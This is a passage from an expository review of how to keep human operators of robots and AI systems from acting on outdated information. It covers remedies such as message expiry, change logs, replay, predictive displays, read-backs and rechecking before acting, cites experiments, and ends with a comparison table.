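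A display can give each message an expiry time, hiding it or greying it out when it reaches a certain age, but the right age is hard to choose. If a robot changes its plan once a minute on average, a message has a 90% chance of still being true after 6 seconds and a 50% chance after 42 seconds. Hiding messages after 6 seconds removes nine true ones for every false one, while waiting 42 seconds leaves many false ones on the screen, and half of those finally removed are still true. Relabelling an old message "last known plan" instead of hiding it would keep the information and make its age harder to miss.

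Expiry works without a radio link because the display needs only a clock. Withdrawing a message is more precise, since the system cancels it when the facts change, but the cancellation has to reach the operator. Robot A was out of range, so it couldn't have withdrawn anything. The two methods complement each other, though neither removes a belief that the operator already holds.

An explicit notice might stop a stale explanation from leading to further errors. Dix and colleagues suggest that a system keep a record of its explanations and check each new decision against them. If a decision seems to conflict with an earlier explanation, the system can point this out, or it can also give a reason, such as "I know I said A before, but this is different because of B".

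A notice that gives a reason is probably better for operators. In the warehouse-fire experiments, a false belief had less influence when people learned of another possible cause. "Robot A is no longer in the east corridor" corrects the operator's map, but "Robot A left the east corridor because a doorway was blocked" also explains why the rooms are unsearched. People would soon learn to ignore these notices if a system sent one after every small change. The tests of notices described earlier were on AI agents, not people.

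### Listing changes or replaying them

Operators also miss changes because they were looking elsewhere. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested ways to help them catch up. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval map and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving. Each person had one of five displays:

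- the current map with no aid
- a replay button that showed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed
- the same replay with red triangles marking the aircraft that had changed
- red triangles on the live map, without a replay
- a change log, which listed the time of each change, the aircraft and what had changed

People with the change log missed no changes. After an interruption, they took about 10 seconds to report each change that had happened in the meantime, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid. People with the basic replay took 32 seconds and reported only half of the changes. Triangles on the live map helped people notice that an aircraft had changed, but not how. People with this aid made the most errors because they often guessed.

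The replay shows everything that happened in a two-minute gap in six seconds. The viewer still has to spot one change among 50 moving aircraft, now at 20 times the speed, and this takes time that people with no aid could spend looking at the current map. In an analysis that separated easy changes from difficult ones, people with the basic replay were slower than people with no aid. They still used it about 30 times per session, and its use did not decline, so its popularity was not evidence that it helped.

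*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that unaided users missed as many as 48% of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions and 30% of those that occurred while they were watching. The paper divides recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, remembering the task afterwards, detecting what changed, and working out what the changes mean. A change log takes over detection only if the software can identify which changes are significant, and the operator still has to work out what they mean.

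A later experiment, reported in *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), shows how this can go wrong. Fifty-one students defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, deciding which threats were most urgent and firing missiles. While doing this work, they also had to notice when an aircraft became hostile. About half of them had the same kind of log.

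| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Mental load (1–10) | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The difference in missed changes could easily be due to chance, but people with the log also let significantly more aircraft hit the ship. They spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the log, but they more often looked at a changed aircraft, or at its log entry, without noticing the change.

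Vallières and colleagues then gave 39 other students only the task of reporting aircraft that had become hostile. This time the log reduced missed changes, sped up detection and lowered workload. The log listed trivial changes alongside critical ones in both experiments, so clutter alone can't explain why it failed in the first. It seems more likely that participants in the first experiment were already too busy to attend to another table.

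An operator who directs several robots is more like the students with several jobs. A log for that operator should probably be short and might list only changes that affect a decision the operator has already made. Robot A's move to the west would qualify because robot B's orders depended on it, but an ordinary turn at a corner would not. These experiments didn't test such a log. Aids for catching up can help in complex work, though. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a simulated drone mission in which interruption assistance helped people recover faster and more accurately.

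### Predicting the present from old information

A predictive display estimates what is happening now, so the operator doesn't have to. In the Moon-driving experiment, the predicted path sped drivers up. Cardinaels and colleagues report that all 24 drivers reached the target within the five-minute limit with the predicted path, while two failed to reach it in time with the video alone and four with the timeline.

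The display calculates the path from the commands already sent and the distance between the robot's wheels, assuming that the wheels never slip. It draws a straight line when both wheels turn at the same speed and a curve when one turns faster.

Such a prediction can go wrong if a wheel slips slightly. Suppose the wheels are 30 centimetres apart and should both move at 0.2 metres per second, but the left one loses 5% of its speed. The display predicts a straight path while the robot slowly curves to the left. After a delay of 2.56 seconds, the prediction is off by about 2 centimetres sideways. After ten seconds, it is off by 32 centimetres, because the error grows with roughly the square of the delay.

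The cone, which allowed for drift, gave a more accurate picture but did not reliably increase speed. One driver said they had ended up looking mainly at a single point on it. Some found it useful for judging whether the robot might hit a rock. Showing the uncertainty seems to have helped people recognize risks more than it helped them steer.

The experiment also made prediction easier than it would be with a real robot. The display took the robot's position directly from the simulation, whereas a real system would have to estimate it. More importantly, the simulated robot did only what the driver told it. A robot that chooses its own tasks can make a prediction wrong by switching tasks. A predictive display might have shown robot A's operator the robot moving smoothly down the east corridor long after it had left. A moving symbol looks more current than an old message, so the operator might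 have trusted it more. To prevent this, a display could stop predicting once the robot has sent no update for longer than its plans usually last.

People do need help with prediction. In *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation Radar on General Aviation Pilots' Flight* (2015), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Knecht and Frazier showed pilots animated radar images of simulated storms and asked them to judge how close a planned route would come to dangerous weather. The pilots did much worse when the weather moved, whether it moved quickly or slowly and whether the gaps between storms were opening or closing. *Current NEXRAD Cannot Reliably Enable Safe Flight Around Heavy Weather* (2016) describes an experiment of the same design with 21 pilots.

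The judgement is difficult because the pilot has to combine the aircraft's movement with the storm's. Suppose an aircraft is flying north at 120 knots, and a small storm is 20 nautical miles ahead and 10 miles to the west. If the storm stays still, the aircraft will pass 10 miles from it. If the storm is moving east at 30 knots, the closest distance falls to 4.9 miles. If the radar image is also eight minutes old, the storm is already 4 miles further east than the image shows, and the aircraft will pass within about one mile of it. A single image does not show this. An animation shows where the storm has been, but the pilot still has to work out where the storm and the aircraft will be at the same moment.

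Knecht and Frazier doubt that training alone would solve the problem. They suggest that the display show how far the aircraft and the weather are likely to travel in the next half hour, and that it calculate the closest distance between them for the pilot. They did not test these features. The predictions could be wrong, since storms grow, fade and change direction, and a pilot who sees a calculated distance of five miles may forget that it depends on a forecast.

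### Checks between one error and the next

The remaining remedies accept that the operator may already believe something false. Their purpose is to keep that belief from causing a second error.

In aviation and other fields, people repeat instructions back to make sure they heard them correctly. This wouldn't have helped in the robot example, because robot B could have repeated "going west" correctly and the order would still have been a mistake. It would be more useful to repeat the assumption behind the order, as in "Going west because robot A is in the east." A person or a program could then check the assumption.

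The check also needs a better source than the operator had. If the software uses the same old map, it will confirm the false belief and make the operator more confident in it. A good answer would be "Last contact with robot A was two minutes ago", which shows the operator that the robot's current state is unknown. Each exchange takes a few seconds and some attention, so the check suits orders that are hard to reverse better than routine ones.

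A system can also recheck the facts just before it acts, as the purchasing software did with its budgets, so that they have less time to change between the check and the action. If a relevant fact changes every ten minutes on average, there is a 39% chance that it has changed since a person approved the action five minutes ago. If the system checks two seconds before acting, the chance that it changes after the check is 0.3%. Rechecking is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or cutting into tissue.

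The tests with AI agents showed that rechecking can miss changes nobody planned for and can leave work undone. A robot may also have no way to consult the base station. Even then, robot B could have used its own sensors. If it had found robot A in the west corridor, it could have stopped and reported this before both robots searched the same rooms.

The last opportunity comes when something surprises the operator, such as the unsearched corridor. The surprise is evidence that one of the operator's beliefs is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Suppose search robots break down on 2% of missions and change their plans while out of contact on 20%, and either event would look the same on the map. A change of plan is then ten times as likely as a breakdown, but an operator who acts immediately may never consider it.

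A pause gives the operator time to consider other explanations. Because information can go out of date during a pause, the operator should also use it to get new information, for example by asking robot B whether it can see robot A. Preparing this response in advance would make it easier to follow under stress. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* includes prepared routines among its six guidelines, which come from a literature review and expert workshops.

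The two-state error chain from the mathematical models gives a rough estimate of how much pausing could help. Suppose operators notice half of their errors, and pausing after those errors halves the risk of a follow-on error. The average chance of an error after an error then falls from 40% to 30%. The overall error rate falls only from 7.7% to 6.7%, but the chance that any three consecutive steps are all errors halves, from 1.2% to 0.6%. The benefit comes only from errors that operators notice, and a stale belief makes errors harder to notice.

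### The remedies compared

The last column shows whether researchers checked if an earlier error or false belief led to later errors.

| Remedy | Link it is meant to break | Kind of evidence | Later errors measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting messages to the time available | Slow delivery and understanding | Simulated people (Hsu and colleagues) | No |
| Sending messages only at chosen moments | Too many messages to read | Small pilot test of the version without limits | No |
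| Describing goals instead of actions | Messages that soon become false | Calculation | No |
| Committing to a plan or a reason | Behaviour that departs from the explanation | Calculation and a proposal (Dix and colleagues) | No |
| Giving each reason when needed | Long wait between explanation and use | Experiment with people (Zakershahrak and colleagues) | No |
| Briefings and reviews | Dependence on messages during the task | Proposal | No |
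| Compatible updates | Outdated mental model | People for the problem, software tests for the remedy | Yes for the problem, no for the remedy |
| Timestamps, expiry and withdrawal | Old messages that look current | Accidents for the problem, calculation for expiry | No |
| Notices that an explanation no longer holds | False belief that persists | Proposal for people, tests with AI agents | No |
| Change log | Changes that go unnoticed | Experiments with people, with mixed results (St. John and colleagues, Vallières and colleagues) | No |
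| Instant replay | Changes that go unnoticed | Experiment with people, no benefit (St. John and colleagues) | No |
| Predicted path | Acting on an old position | Experiment with people (Cardinaels and colleagues) | No |
| Projected weather | Misjudging future distances | People for the problem, proposal for the remedy (Knecht and Frazier) | No |
| Repeating back the assumption | False belief behind an order | Reasoning from examples | No |
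| Rechecking before acting | Approval that has gone stale | Scripted software tests | No |
| Repairing an AI agent's notes | One false record that affects many tasks | Tests with a coding agent | Yes, over four tasks in a row |
| Pausing after a surprise | First error leading to a second | Calculation | No |
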